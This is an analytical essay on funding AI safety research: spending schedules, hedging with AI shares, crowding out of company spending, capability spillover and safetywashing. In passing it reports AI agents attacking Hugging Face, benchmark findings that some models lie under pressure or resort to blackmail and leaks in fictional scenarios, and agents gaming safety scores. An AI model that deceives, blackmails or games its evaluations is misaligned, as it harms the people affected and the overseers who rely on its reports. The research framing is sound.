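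If AGI has an even chance of arriving by around 2050, the optimal spending rate in the model peaks at 3% of capital a year. If it has an even chance of arriving within a decade, the optimal rate is 5% a year for the first ten years. If the even chance is a century away, the optimal rate is zero for 50 years and then about 1% a year.

These rates are low partly because the model values any money left over after AGI arrives safely. An earlier version that gave leftover money no value spent much more each decade, and sometimes spent the entire budget at once. That version may better suit a foundation that cares only about safety research. Dickens assumes that money can instantly buy research on any scale, which makes saving look easier than it is. But the model also leaves out any fall in the price of research, which makes saving look less attractive than it might be.

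When a reader asked about people instead of money, Dickens adapted the model. If the field starts with 1% of the labor it needs and grows by 20% a year through recruitment, all effort in the model goes into recruitment until 2050. Dickens wasn't sure this version was right, but it shows that a good reason to postpone direct research may be a reason to invest in people rather than save money.

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) recommend that funders spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders were then spending at most 3%. In their model, donors build up two stocks, safety research and influence over AI development, with diminishing returns to both. The model also allows for a "fire alarm", a warning shortly before AGI of when it will arrive, so that donors can try to spend their remaining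 capital.

The alarm makes saving safer only if donors recognise it and can still buy something useful. A foundation that took six months to choose grants would gain little from a three-month warning. In all the results of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, the heaviest spending begins after the most likely year for AGI. One reader commented that this was so counterintuitive that it might discredit the model. The timing isn't absurd, because the single most likely year can come well before the year by which AGI is 50% likely to have arrived, but it leaves donors badly exposed if AGI arrives early.

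*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) estimates how much a funder gains by correcting a mistake about timing. A funder nearly certain of medium timelines improves the outcome by 40% if it learns that timelines are short and changes its plan. Correcting the opposite mistake improves the outcome by 20%. These results depend on Cook's guesses about the inputs, but they suggest that a funder unsure about timing should lean toward spending early.

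Even the cautious rates imply a lot of spending today. If $100 billion is available, spending 3% a year means $3 billion, 5% means $5 billion and 35% means $35 billion, compared with the $1.8 billion that the main funders may commit in 2026. Safety organisations couldn't use $35 billion a year, but neither model supports holding spending at its present level if the money becomes available.

### Holding AI shares as a hedge

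A funder that saves can use mission hedging, which means buying assets that gain value when the problem it works on gets worse. A safety foundation would hold shares in AI companies, so that it would have more money if AI advanced unusually fast, when safety research would be most urgent.

Suppose a foundation invests $100 million and AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Ordinary shares grow to $110 million either way. AI shares grow to $180 million if progress is fast and fall to $40 million if it is slow, so their average is also $110 million. Suppose also that a dollar does three times as much good when progress is fast. If one unit is the good that $1 million does when progress is slow, the ordinary shares fund an average of 220 units and the AI shares 290. Holding AI shares as a hedge therefore does more good on average, even though the average return is the same.

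The advantage of AI shares disappears if safety research already has plenty of money when AI advances quickly. Anthropic's founders and employees already hold AI shares, and Coefficient's main donor is probably exposed to AI as well. If they donate heavily when AI advances quickly, an extra dollar might do only 0.8 times as much good as it would if AI advanced slowly. The ordinary shares are then worth 99 units and the AI shares 92. A donor who wants to protect the whole field might therefore hold fewer AI shares than usual, so that safety research can continue if AI companies' values collapse.

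AI shares are also an imperfect measure of AI progress. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* argues that developers will struggle to make large profits if competitors soon match each new model at a lower price. AI could then advance quickly and become very cheap while its developers' shares fell. Chip makers' shares might be a better hedge in that case, but they would lose value if more efficient models reduced demand for chips.

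The main ethical objection is a conflict of interest. A foundation with most of its money in AI shares loses money if a regulator delays a dangerous model or if one of its grantees finds a serious flaw. Staff who sincerely support safety may still hesitate to fund work that could cut next year's budget. The conflict is greatest when the research is about a company that makes up most of the foundation's portfolio.

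The foundation can reduce the conflict by buying a broad fund instead of one company's shares, and by letting independent managers make the investments without telling grantmakers the details. It can also publish its holdings and fix a schedule for selling them. A broad fund weakens the hedge, because it gains less when AI advances quickly. None of these steps removes the foundation's interest in a high price for AI shares.

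### Between spending and saving

A funder worried about access can buy some computing in advance. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, and a group with prepaid hours on older chips misses that gain. But it can still run newer, more efficient open-weight models on those chips. If it had prepaid for tokens from one fixed model instead, it would miss both the hardware and the model improvements.

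Suppose a funder can prepay now for a year's access or invest the money at 10% and rent chips next year. If rental prices follow Epoch's trend, waiting buys 1.64 times as much computing. Prepaying is better only if there is more than a 39% chance that the funder couldn't rent chips at all next year. Rental prices may fall more slowly than the trend if demand stays ahead of supply, which would favor prepaying. But a funder that prepays also risks losing its money if the supplier fails.

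A safety group could reserve access to closed models by paying a developer now for the right to buy a set amount of time on its newest system later, even if the developer hasn't released that system. Suppose a funder saves $10 million and has a 50% chance of being able to spend it on labor from such systems. A contract that raised the chance to 90% would be worth up to about $4.4 million, because a 90% chance of spending the remaining $5.6 million gives the same expected spending, about $5 million, as a 50% chance of spending $10 million.

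Few developers would promise access to an unreleased system without conditions such as strong security, and a government might forbid the sale even if the contract allowed it. The agreement would need to define the newest system by its capabilities or its use inside the company, so that the developer couldn't supply an older model as the newest. If the developer broke the agreement, a refund would help less than usual because the money might no longer buy comparable labor anywhere.

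Building tools now depends less on any developer. Suppose a funder invests $10 million for a year at 10%, then pays $200 for tokens and $300 for two hours of expert review per result. It can buy 22,000 results. If it instead spends $1 million now on benchmarks and software that halve the review time, the remaining $9 million grows to $9.9 million and buys about 28,300 results at $350 each. The funder also needs only about 28,000 hours of expert time instead of 44,000.

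The tools might fail or become obsolete, so the funder should prefer tools that work with many models. Small trials with today's agents can also show which research they do well and where they mislead their supervisors. If AI labor improves as quickly as the optimists expect, groups with that experience can start large projects immediately. If it doesn't, they will still have better tools and more people who can do the research themselves.

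## Whether safety subsidies replace money that would have been spent anyway

A funder has to ask how much of the research would have happened without its money. A subsidy can lose its effect because the recipient moves its own money elsewhere (fungibility), other funders or laboratories spend less (crowding out), or suppliers raise their prices. In other fields, public research money has sometimes replaced private spending and sometimes attracted more of it. In AI safety, subsidies probably lose the least effect when the research is of little commercial use to any one company and the group doing it is short of money.

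### Three ways to lose part of a $10 million grant

Suppose a nonprofit planned to spend $6 million of its own money on safety experiments run by AI agents, and a foundation gives it $10 million for the same purpose. The nonprofit spends the grant on experiments and moves its own $6 million to a public information campaign, so the grant adds only $4 million of experiments. If the nonprofit had moved the $6 million to another safety project, spending on safety research would have grown by the full $10 million, though $6 million of that would have gone to a project the foundation didn't choose.

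Crowding out happens when other funders give less because of the subsidy. Suppose the $10 million goes to a research group that was also expecting $3 million from another foundation and $2 million from an AI company. Both withdraw when they hear about the grant, so the group is only $5 million better off. The field as a whole may lose less than the group does. If the other foundation gives its $3 million to a different safety group, safety research loses only the company's $2 million.

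A grant can also raise the price of what it pays for. Suppose safety groups spend $100 million a year on a scarce kind of researcher, and a foundation gives them another $10 million to hire more. If competition for these researchers raises their pay by 8%, the groups can hire only about 2% more of them.

When all three losses affect the same grant, they compound. If each removes 30% of what is left, a $10 million grant adds about $3.4 million of research.

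### The argument that companies would have paid

AI companies are the funders whose reaction matters most, because they already spend large sums on safety. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a 2026 forum post, sets out an argument that outside funding for commercially useful safety work mostly replaces theirs. It has four premises:

1. Safety work benefits AI companies commercially, because it protects their brands and prevents harm that could lead to lawsuits or regulation.
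2. A company keeps adding to its safety budget until another dollar there would earn it no more than another dollar of capabilities research.
3. When outsiders do safety work that the company can use, it gains less from doing more of its own.
4. The company therefore cuts its safety spending until the two returns are equal again, and spends most of what it saves on capabilities.

The author concludes that funding such work has an impact of "roughly zero". For example, suppose a company spends $1 billion on research and always wants 6% of the total to be safety work. It spends $60 million on safety and $940 million on capabilities. Outsiders then do $10 million of safety research that is just as useful to the company as its own. The company now counts $1.01 billion of research in total and wants $60.6 million of it to be safety work, so it cuts its own safety spending to $50.6 million. Total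 safety research rises by only $0.6 million, and the company moves $9.4 million of its own money to capabilities.

The result changes if the company can use only part of the outside work in place of its own.

| Part of the $10 million that can replace the company's own work | Cut in the company's safety spending | Net gain in safety research |
|---|---|---|
| All | $9.4 million | $0.6 million |
| Half | $4.7 million | $5.3 million |
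| One-fifth | $1.9 million | $8.1 million |
| None | $0 | $10 million |

The argument's first premise has become more plausible since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack showed companies how damaging a safety failure could be. The author thinks commercial incentives for this kind of work were quite weak until recently, so doesn't conclude that funders have wasted most past grants.

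The second premise assumes that companies weigh safety only by its commercial return, though the author accepts that some may also spend money to prevent a catastrophe for its own sake. OpenAI's failure to give its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised fits the premise, but one team's budget can't show how a company would respond to an outside grant.

The third premise does not hold for work that is useful to many companies but not profitable for any one of them to do. Suppose a tool for monitoring AI agents costs $10 million to develop and is worth $4 million to each of five companies. No company would build it alone, although together they would gain $20 million. A grant for the tool would replace no company spending, even though the tool is commercially useful. If the tool were worth $12 million to one company, that company would probably have built it without a grant.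 Commercial usefulness is therefore a reason for a funder to suspect that companies would pay for the work themselves, but not proof that they would.

The last premise applies less to a company that can raise money easily. Anthropic received about $79 billion from its stock listing, so saving $10 million probably wouldn't lead it to run a capabilities experiment it would otherwise have skipped. The grant would still replace safety spending, but it might not increase capabilities spending. The author also considers this harm small because companies' safety budgets are small.

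### Work that companies have little reason to buy

The author makes an exception for work that mainly reduces the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe and does little to protect a company's business. Examples are ambitious attempts to align much more capable systems and research on how countries could verify an AI treaty. Companies would do little of this work themselves, so outside money would replace little of their own spending. *When is AI safety research harmful* makes a similar distinction between highly theoretical safety research, which probably wouldn't happen otherwise, and experimental research, which is more likely to happen anyway.

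This favours grants like Coefficient Giving's to Resolution, which plans to work mainly on theory. But a company that sees no commercial reason to pay for a method may also see no reason to use it. Research on monitoring today's agents may be more likely to be used than research on a distant form of AI, but also more likely to be funded without a subsidy. A funder could make neglected work more likely to be used by also paying to test it on current models, or by supporting rules that would require companies to use it if it succeeds.

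It also matters who does the research. The author argues that people who care about catastrophic risks should still do safety research inside companies, because others might optimise for measures that look good while leaving a deceptive system in place. A grant could therefore improve the quality of safety research without increasing the amount.

The post also describes a slower kind of crowding out, which it compares to a thermostat. Visible accidents worry companies and governments, which leads to more safety work. That work makes accidents rarer, so the worry fades. A grant that prevents a small accident might therefore also prevent the spending or regulation that the accident would have prompted.

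This second argument is more speculative. The author calls the adjustment delayed and jerky. Governments could respond to an accident with a useless rule or none at all, and the accident could do serious harm. It would be reckless to withhold a safeguard that works now in the hope that a failure will bring better policy later. The argument is a better reason to fund research that reveals dangerous behaviour in controlled tests, which can raise concern without hurting anyone.

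### When suppliers raise their prices

Price effects can weaken a grant even when the recipient and other funders keep all their own money in safety research. If subsidised buyers make up the whole market, the sellers' share of a small subsidy is

eD/(eD + eS)

where eD is the price elasticity of demand (called e earlier) and eS is the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which sellers offer more when the price rises by 1%.

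For example, suppose eD is 1, eS is 0.25, and a subsidy covers 10% of the price. If the price that sellers receive rises by x%, they offer 0.25x% more. The buyers' own cost falls by (10 − x)%, so they want (10 − x)% more. Supply and demand match when x is 8, so sellers gain 80% of the subsidy and the quantity rises by only 2%, as in the hiring example above.

A subsidy to safety groups raises the price less when they are only part of the market. If other buyers respond to price in the same way, the price increase is proportional to the safety groups' share of purchases. The table uses the same elasticities and 10% subsidy as before. The shares in the first two rows are assumptions. The third is based on the assumption that the main philanthropic funders spend a fifth of their $1.8 billion on computing, and compares that amount with the four largest technology companies' capital spending.

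| What safety groups buy | Their share of the market | Rise in price | Part of their extra purchases taken from other buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists whom only safety groups hire | 100% | 8% | none |
| Researchers whom other employers also want | 50% | 4% | about two-thirds |
| AI chips | 0.05% | 0.004% | about four-fifths |

Safety groups therefore have almost no effect on the price of chips, even if chip makers can't quickly produce more. The same should be true of tokens, because other customers buy nearly all of them. But safety researchers are scarce, so much of a subsidy for their work can go to higher pay rather than more research. In the earlier example of a day of research, the researcher's time made up 70% of the cost, so this problem can affect most of the spending.

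A subsidy's effect also depends on where safety groups hire their researchers from. If they come from teams making models more capable, S/C rises both because safety research grows and because capabilities research shrinks. If they come from a university's safety group, the subsidy has only moved safety research from one employer to another.

The best-known evidence comes from American government research spending. Goolsbee (1998) used census survey data on the pay of scientific workers in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* Salaries make up most research spending, and the supply of scientists responds slowly to pay. When the government spent more on research, wages rose significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is closely related to defence.

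According to Postrel (1999), in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, Goolsbee found that mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers also gained between 1968 and 1994, but mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, did not. This makes it more likely that government spending caused the increases, because a general rise in engineers' pay would have reached both groups. Postrel writes that most of the money went to higher salaries, while Goolsbee claims only "a significant fraction" in his own summary.

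Goolsbee concludes that conventional estimates of what research subsidies achieve may be 30 to 50% too high. If so, a programme that seems to add $10 million of research really adds between $6.7 million and $7.7 million. Employers without subsidies also have to pay researchers more. For example, computer makers that received no federal money had to raise electrical engineers' pay, which left them less to spend on other research.

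Newer evidence suggests that the supply elasticity of researchers is even lower than the 0.25 in the example. *Defensive Hiring* uses estimates, based on share prices, of the value of American patents from 1970 to 2019. When the average value of patents in a field rose by 1%, the number of inventors in that field rose by 0.14%. The response fell from 0.17% before 1996 to 0.07% afterwards. If eD is 1, a supply elasticity of 0.14 would give researchers 88% of a subsidy. But inventors may receive only a small part of a patent's value, so researchers could respond more strongly to a direct pay rise.

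The supply of researchers also grows over time as higher pay attracts students and people from related fields. A machine-learning researcher can probably move into safety faster than a lawyer can become an aeronautical engineer. The shortage will likely last longest for people experienced enough to supervise agents and judge open-ended research.

### What public research money did in other fields

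Economists have studied for decades whether government research money replaces companies' own. In *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, David, Hall and Toole (1999) model a company that ranks its possible projects by expected return and funds them until the next one isn't worth the cost of raising the money for it. A grant increases the company's research spending by the full amount if the company can't raise any more money, and by less if it can raise more at a rising cost. A grant can also attract private money if investors take it as a sign that the company is less risky.

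Their review covers 33 sets of results, 11 of which find that public money replaced private research spending overall. These include 9 of the 19 studies of companies or parts of companies, but only 2 of the 14 studies of whole industries or countries.

The studies of industries and countries may be too favourable to subsidies. A promising new technology attracts both government and company spending, so the two can rise together even if neither causes the other. Government demand also raises researchers' pay, which increases companies' spending without adding research. David and colleagues doubt that one answer fits all subsidies, and they warn against treating a count of studies as a measurement.

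Individual results vary widely. Scott Wallsten's study of small firms found that each public dollar replaced a private dollar, while a study of basic research across the United States found that each public dollar attracted an extra private dollar. Toole, one of the reviewers, found in a study of American drug companies that a 1% increase in the stock of public basic research raised private research spending by about half a percent, but only after six to eight years.

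*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019), a more recent study, deals better with cause and effect. It uses changes in defence research spending to predict how much government money each industry would receive. Military priorities often change for reasons unrelated to an industry's commercial prospects, so these spending changes come closer to an experiment than ordinary grants do. In data on industries in rich countries and on French companies, a 10% increase in government-funded research led to 5% to 6% more privately funded research.

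How much private money these percentages represent depends on how much each side already spends. If a government spends $100 million on research in an industry and companies spend $400 million, another $10 million of public money would attract $20 million to $24 million of private money. If companies spend only $50 million, it would attract at most $3 million. Some of the increase could go to higher pay, as Goolsbee's findings suggest.

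Sabrina Howell's 2017 study of small-business research grants from the US Department of Energy compared applicants ranked just above and just below the cutoff for an award. A first grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a firm's chance of later getting venture capital, from about 10% to 19%. The effect was stronger for firms short of money. Later grants of about $1 million did little. This suggests the first test of an idea can be worth subsidising even when its later development isn't.

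Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2019) studied medical research funded by the US National Institutes of Health. They used quirks in the agency's funding rules that gave some research areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. An extra $10 million for an area led to about 2.7 more patents by private companies. Patents measure useful results rather than private spending, so the study supports the value of public research but doesn't show how much private money it attracted or replaced.

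### Which conditions carry over

The evidence on firms short of money applies best to new safety nonprofits and small university groups. Many of them couldn't borrow to pay for a large experiment, so a grant is more likely to make the experiment happen. The evidence applies poorly to the leading AI companies, which can raise billions of dollars and already employ safety researchers. A compute grant to one of them would mostly pay for work the company could afford to do itself.

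Evidence from medical research supports funding basic questions whose answers many organisations can use. But safety research is organised differently, with companies and well-funded nonprofits increasingly doing it instead of universities, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. A university result may therefore take longer to reach the people training the most advanced models. The drug industry's six-to-eight-year delay would also be too long if dangerous systems arrive sooner.

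Defence research resembles safety procurement more than safety grants. A company with a military contract has a reason to invest its own money, because the government may later buy the finished product. A safety grant usually offers no such prospect. A government that funded better agent monitoring would be more likely to attract private money if it also planned to require that monitoring in future contracts.

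David and colleagues expect public money to attract private research more readily when it is a small part of total demand and when the supply of researchers is elastic. Public money is a small part of the demand for chips and tokens, but it isn't clear that either condition holds for experienced safety researchers. Even when private spending follows a safety grant, a company might spend the money on using the results to improve its products rather than on safety.

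### Grants that add more research

A funder can reduce the risk of replacing existing spending by agreeing on a baseline with the recipient and paying only for work above it. Suppose a company already gives $20 million a year to outside safety groups. A foundation that matched every dollar would owe $20 million even if the company gave nothing extra. If the foundation matched only donations above $20 million, it would pay nothing until the company increased its giving.

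Even then, the company might have already planned to increase its giving to $30 million, in which case the foundation would pay $10 million for no change. For a fast-growing company, a baseline set as a share of its research budget works better than a fixed sum. Averaging the baseline over several past years also makes it harder for the company to lower it by cutting its giving just before the agreement.

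Matching can also keep other funders involved. If a foundation will cover half of a project only when another funder covers the rest, neither can leave the whole bill to the other. But a neglected project may have nobody willing to pay the other half, so this rule could exclude the work where a subsidy would add the most. Matching therefore suits projects that companies have some reason to support, while theoretical research that no company wants may need full funding.

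Grantmakers need an incentive to look for neglected work. David and colleagues warn that public agencies often want a high success rate, which pushes them towards projects that companies would gladly have funded. In *The R&D Boondoggle*, Wallsten proposes rewarding officials for choosing socially valuable projects but not for choosing ones that firms would undertake anyway, though he accepts that this would be difficult in practice. A foundation that praises grantmakers whenever a laboratory adopts their grantees' work could create the same problem.

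Tracking rejected applicants would provide some evidence. Britain's Alignment Project shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60. If 20 of the 41 rejected projects went ahead at full size with other money, the funder might guess that about half of the projects it supported would have done the same without its grant. The comparison is best near the cutoff, as in Howell's study, because the strongest proposals would have found other funders more easily. It would still miss any projects that other funders dropped to make room for the rejected ones.

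A funder can limit price effects by paying for training as well as jobs. *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* (Romer, 2001) contrasts increasing the number of scientists with subsidising the employers who compete for them. Training takes time, and some graduates will join AI companies, where they may replace people the company would have hired anyway. Raising a grant budget gradually also gives the supply of researchers time to grow. When trained supervisors have time to spare, tokens and chips are a better use of extra money because safety groups' purchases barely affect their price.

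Publishing results makes them available to groups that couldn't have paid for the research, and helps other funders avoid repeating it. It can also increase crowding out, because every company that uses a published method saves the cost of developing it. Publication is therefore most valuable for tools and findings that many developers need but none would pay for alone. If companies published their safety research plans before starting the work, outside funders could see which questions the plans left out.

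## Whether subsidized safety research also speeds up capabilities

Teams building more capable systems can also read published safety research. The gain to capabilities research from funded safety research is called capability spillover, and enough of it could cancel the shift toward safety that a grant was meant to produce. Grants pay AI companies too little to matter much, but a single widely used idea can have a far larger effect. For example, one of the methods behind ChatGPT came partly from alignment research.

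### How safety money reaches capabilities research

A safety method can make a product better. Customers won't buy a household robot that occasionally injures someone, so research that prevents these injuries lets the company sell more robots and spend the income on its next model. The research may also lead the company to release a dangerous system sooner, if the method prevents common accidents but not rarer, more serious failures.

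Tools for automating research often work equally well for safety and capabilities research. Software that plans experiments, reruns those with suspicious results and shares findings among agents is as useful for making a model train faster as for making it honest.

Safety programmes can also speed up capabilities research by training people who later move into it. Suppose a programme trains 100 people and 30 of them later join capabilities teams. If 20 of those would have done so anyway, the programme has added 10 capabilities researchers and perhaps made the other 20 better at their jobs. Tracking narrowly rejected applicants would also help a funder estimate how many would have joined capabilities teams without the programme.

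Finally, safety groups use grant money to pay AI companies for model usage. If the main philanthropic funders spend a fifth of their $1.8 billion on computing in 2026, and all of that $360 million goes to OpenAI and Anthropic, it would be about 0.3% of the two companies' revenue of roughly $107 billion a year. The true share is probably lower, because some of the money rents chips for open-weight models.

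Even that 0.3% overstates the help to capabilities research, because serving the tokens costs money and a company with no spare chips would have sold the same tokens to somebody else. If donors gave $10 billion a year and grantees spent half of it on tokens, that $5 billion would be 4.7% of the same revenue, though the companies' sales would probably have grown too. Credits that a company donates bring it no revenue.

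### Why dollars mislead

Suppose a foundation gives $100 million for safety research, a tenth of the output helps capabilities, and spending on capabilities research is $50 billion a year. That tenth, $10 million of research, equals only 0.02% of capabilities spending. But if one published idea makes all capabilities research 0.5% more productive, the gain is worth $250 million a year, two and a half times the grant.

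That figure shrinks if companies would have found the idea on their own six months later, because the grant is then responsible for only $125 million of the gain. Separately, if only one such grant in 25 produces an idea this useful, the average first-year gain is $10 million per grant, the same as the simple dollar count.

Even if capabilities research gains the full $250 million, the grant can still shift research toward safety. If S/C is 0.064, as in Anthropic's sample week, there is $3.2 billion of safety research and $50 billion of capabilities research. The other $90 million of the grant raises safety research by 2.8%, while the idea raises capabilities research by 0.5%, so S/C rises to about 0.0655. The idea would have to make capabilities research 2.8% more productive, a gain of $1.4 billion, to leave the ratio unchanged.

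A funder who thinks the field is short of time may still object, because capabilities research has sped up. But safety ideas spread in the same way. In this example, a published method that made all safety research 5% more productive would be worth $160 million a year, which is also more than the grant.

### The case of feedback training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example. People rate a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they rate highly. Alignment researchers at OpenAI helped develop the method from 2017 as a foundation for more ambitious proposals, such as AI debate, that also rely on learning from human judgments. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its release in late 2022.

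In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a researcher who led some of this work defends it. A critic argues in the comments that RLHF is almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and compares ChatGPT's effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research. On this view, alignment researchers removed an obstacle to selling chatbots and helped start a race between Google and Microsoft.

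The defender thinks companies could have done nearly as well by training models to imitate good conversations, and would soon have adopted RLHF without alignment researchers' help. In this view, ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how much language models had already improved.

The critic and the defender disagree more about the cause of ChatGPT's effect than about its size. The critic guesses that total AI investment in 2023 was $200–500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of it. The defender can accept that, and guesses that this increase might bring artificial general intelligence forward by one or two weeks. The critic would multiply that by three to five, to roughly three to ten weeks, because more of this money went directly into building such a system. These figures are all guesses, and they cover ChatGPT as a whole rather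 than RLHF alone.

Two OpenAI models from 2022 allow a rough comparison. The first learned from examples that people had rated highly, and its successor used RLHF. The defender sees only a modest improvement, but the models' training data may also have differed. A commenter points instead to "Sydney", an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that behaved too badly to be a viable product. If Microsoft trained Sydney without RLHF, then RLHF mattered a great deal, but the claim that it did so was an outsider's guess.

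If companies would soon have developed RLHF anyway, alignment researchers also brought its safety benefits forward by only a short time. The defender accepts that most research mainly affects timing, but argues that timing matters because, with a basic method in place, researchers could study harder problems, such as models that learn to mislead the people rating them. This defence is reasonable, though the defender is judging their own work. RLHF is good evidence that alignment research can have great commercial value, but people remember it for its unusual success, so it is weak evidence about a typical grant.

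### Safety scores that track capability

A funder may also pay for capabilities research that looks like safety research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how easily this could happen. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks into one capability score, weighted to separate the models as much as possible. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the benchmark results.

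They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety score. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are reversed. Ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. In the table, a higher safety score always means a safer model.

| What the safety benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
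|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Hard science questions used in oversight research (GPQA) | 0.78 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by another AI (TAP) | −0.43 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer (Sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 |

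About half of the benchmarks mostly tracked capability. Even for a single property, the result can depend on the measure used. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.96 on one common measure and 0.20 on another. The first measure also rewards a model for being right more often.

A high correlation means that a team could raise its safety score by building a more capable model, so a funder can't tell from the score which kind of work it paid for. The correlation doesn't show that safety research speeds up capabilities. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers have a reason to describe capabilities work as safety work in grant applications. Testing every method on the same model would help, but they find that researchers often abandon such rules once a benchmark becomes popular.

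Later studies mostly test how models behave rather than what they know, and they give little reason to expect safety to improve automatically as models become more capable. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tested whether 27 models would lie under pressure. Models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between users' ratings of models' general quality and the models' tendency to avoid dangerous actions.

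Larger models don't always behave worse, either. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested agents under pressure to meet performance targets and found that the larger model behaved worse in one model family but better in another. For instance, the larger Qwen model required a scan for a patient with severe abdominal pain and fever, even though the scan ruined its cost score.

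In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured the knowledge of models released in 2024–25. More knowledgeable models completed more tasks (correlation 0.60) but were less likely to avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The negative correlation weakened to −0.16 in a larger set of 40 models. Correlations from such small samples can be misleading. For example, Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between two safety tests across seven models (−0.64), but it disappeared when they tested 18.

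Results for newer models are also mixed. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models handle human rights in people's everyday lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews the wider evidence and reports that some safety properties improve with scale, others worsen and many barely change. However, most of the most closely related studies compare only two to five model sizes or mix different model families.

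These results are mildly reassuring for a funder that pays for progress on honesty or misalignment, because a higher score on either is less likely to be just a capability gain. They don't show whether the method that raised the score would also help a company sell its model, as RLHF did.

The risk of mislabelling is greater when AI agents do the research, because they will try anything that raises the score. A funder could run ability tests like those in Chen and colleagues' experiment to look for large gains. It could also ask applicants to report how closely their safety benchmark tracks capability, as Ren and colleagues recommend for all new safety benchmarks.

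### Three positions on a general research tool

Funders could refuse all dual-use work, meaning work that helps both safety and capabilities. They could fund it when it helps safety proportionally more than capabilities. Or they could accept the spillover because companies would soon find the same ideas themselves.

A grant for a general automated-research tool is a hard test of all three. Suppose the tool would let agents plan, run and check experiments on any topic. As before, there is $3.2 billion of safety research, including $1 billion by outside groups, and $50 billion of capabilities research.

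| Situation | Gain to safety | Gain to capabilities | S/C afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies already have similar tools | $100 million (3.1%) | $50 million (0.1%) | 0.066 |
| The tool is new to everyone | $320 million (10%) | $5 billion (10%) | 0.064 |

Refusing the grant is safest if the tool is new to everyone. Refusal requires no forecast, and it protects the funder from applicants who are too optimistic about their own work. But if companies already have similar tools, refusal gives up a 3.1% gain in safety research to prevent a 0.1% gain in capabilities research. A consistent policy of refusal would also rule out funding much of the software that makes safety research cheaper.

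A funder that compares proportional gains would support the tool in the first situation and reject it in the second. It is hard to know which situation applies, because companies don't publish everything they use. The first seems closer to the truth for the leading companies. OpenAI's heavy use of agents, for example, suggests that it has capable tools of its own. Smaller developers might gain more from a public tool.

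Anyone who argues that companies would soon build the tool anyway needs to say when. In the second situation, bringing the tool forward by three months still adds $1.25 billion of capabilities research. The argument is strongest if companies would keep their tool private, because the grant then speeds up their work only briefly but gives outside safety groups a tool they wouldn't otherwise have had. If companies would sell the tool to everyone, safety groups also get it only three months earlier.

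Comparing proportional gains in safety and capabilities is therefore the best general rule, as long as the funder counts only the gains the grant causes. The funder could favor safety further by giving the tool to safety groups first. Copies may leak, but a tool that needs regular updates and technical support is harder to use without permission than a published idea.

### Conditions that funders attach

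Some funders exclude work whose main effect is to make models more capable. NSF, in partnership with Open Philanthropy, planned to spend $20 million on about 18 projects through *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). The programme excluded proposals that would increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of better performance on standard measures such as accuracy. NSF has since archived it.

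*$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, an announcement of the programme, says the rule excludes research with large side benefits for capabilities. NSF's own wording excludes less. A method that directly improves safety could qualify for a grant even if it also makes models more useful, so the rule might not have excluded RLHF.

CAIS's compute cluster has a stricter ban on general capabilities work, but CAIS defines general capabilities through examples such as accuracy, reasoning and decision-making on typical tasks. The definition doesn't clearly cover making models easier to use, which produced much of RLHF's commercial value, or building tools that speed up research without changing any model's abilities.

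A ban on large training runs would stop a grantee from building a powerful model itself, but it wouldn't stop published ideas from spreading. It would hardly affect a theory group, but it could seriously hamper a group that needs to test whether a safety method still works on the largest models. Resolution has decided to avoid large training runs, which it presents as its own approach rather than as a condition of Coefficient's grant.

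Limits on publication would target those ideas directly, but developers can't adopt a method they don't know about, and other researchers can't check it. NSF required every applicant to submit a data management plan, and CAIS expects the researchers it supports to publish papers, so both programmes tend toward openness.

A funder could instead review sensitive results before publication. It might let grantees publish their findings and safety tests immediately but limit sharing of code that speeds up research to other safety groups. In the earlier example, delaying the idea by six months would prevent up to $125 million of extra capabilities research, provided no company found it in the meantime. The delay would also hold back every safety use of the idea, so a funder should ask for a delay only when the idea helps capabilities proportionally more than safety.
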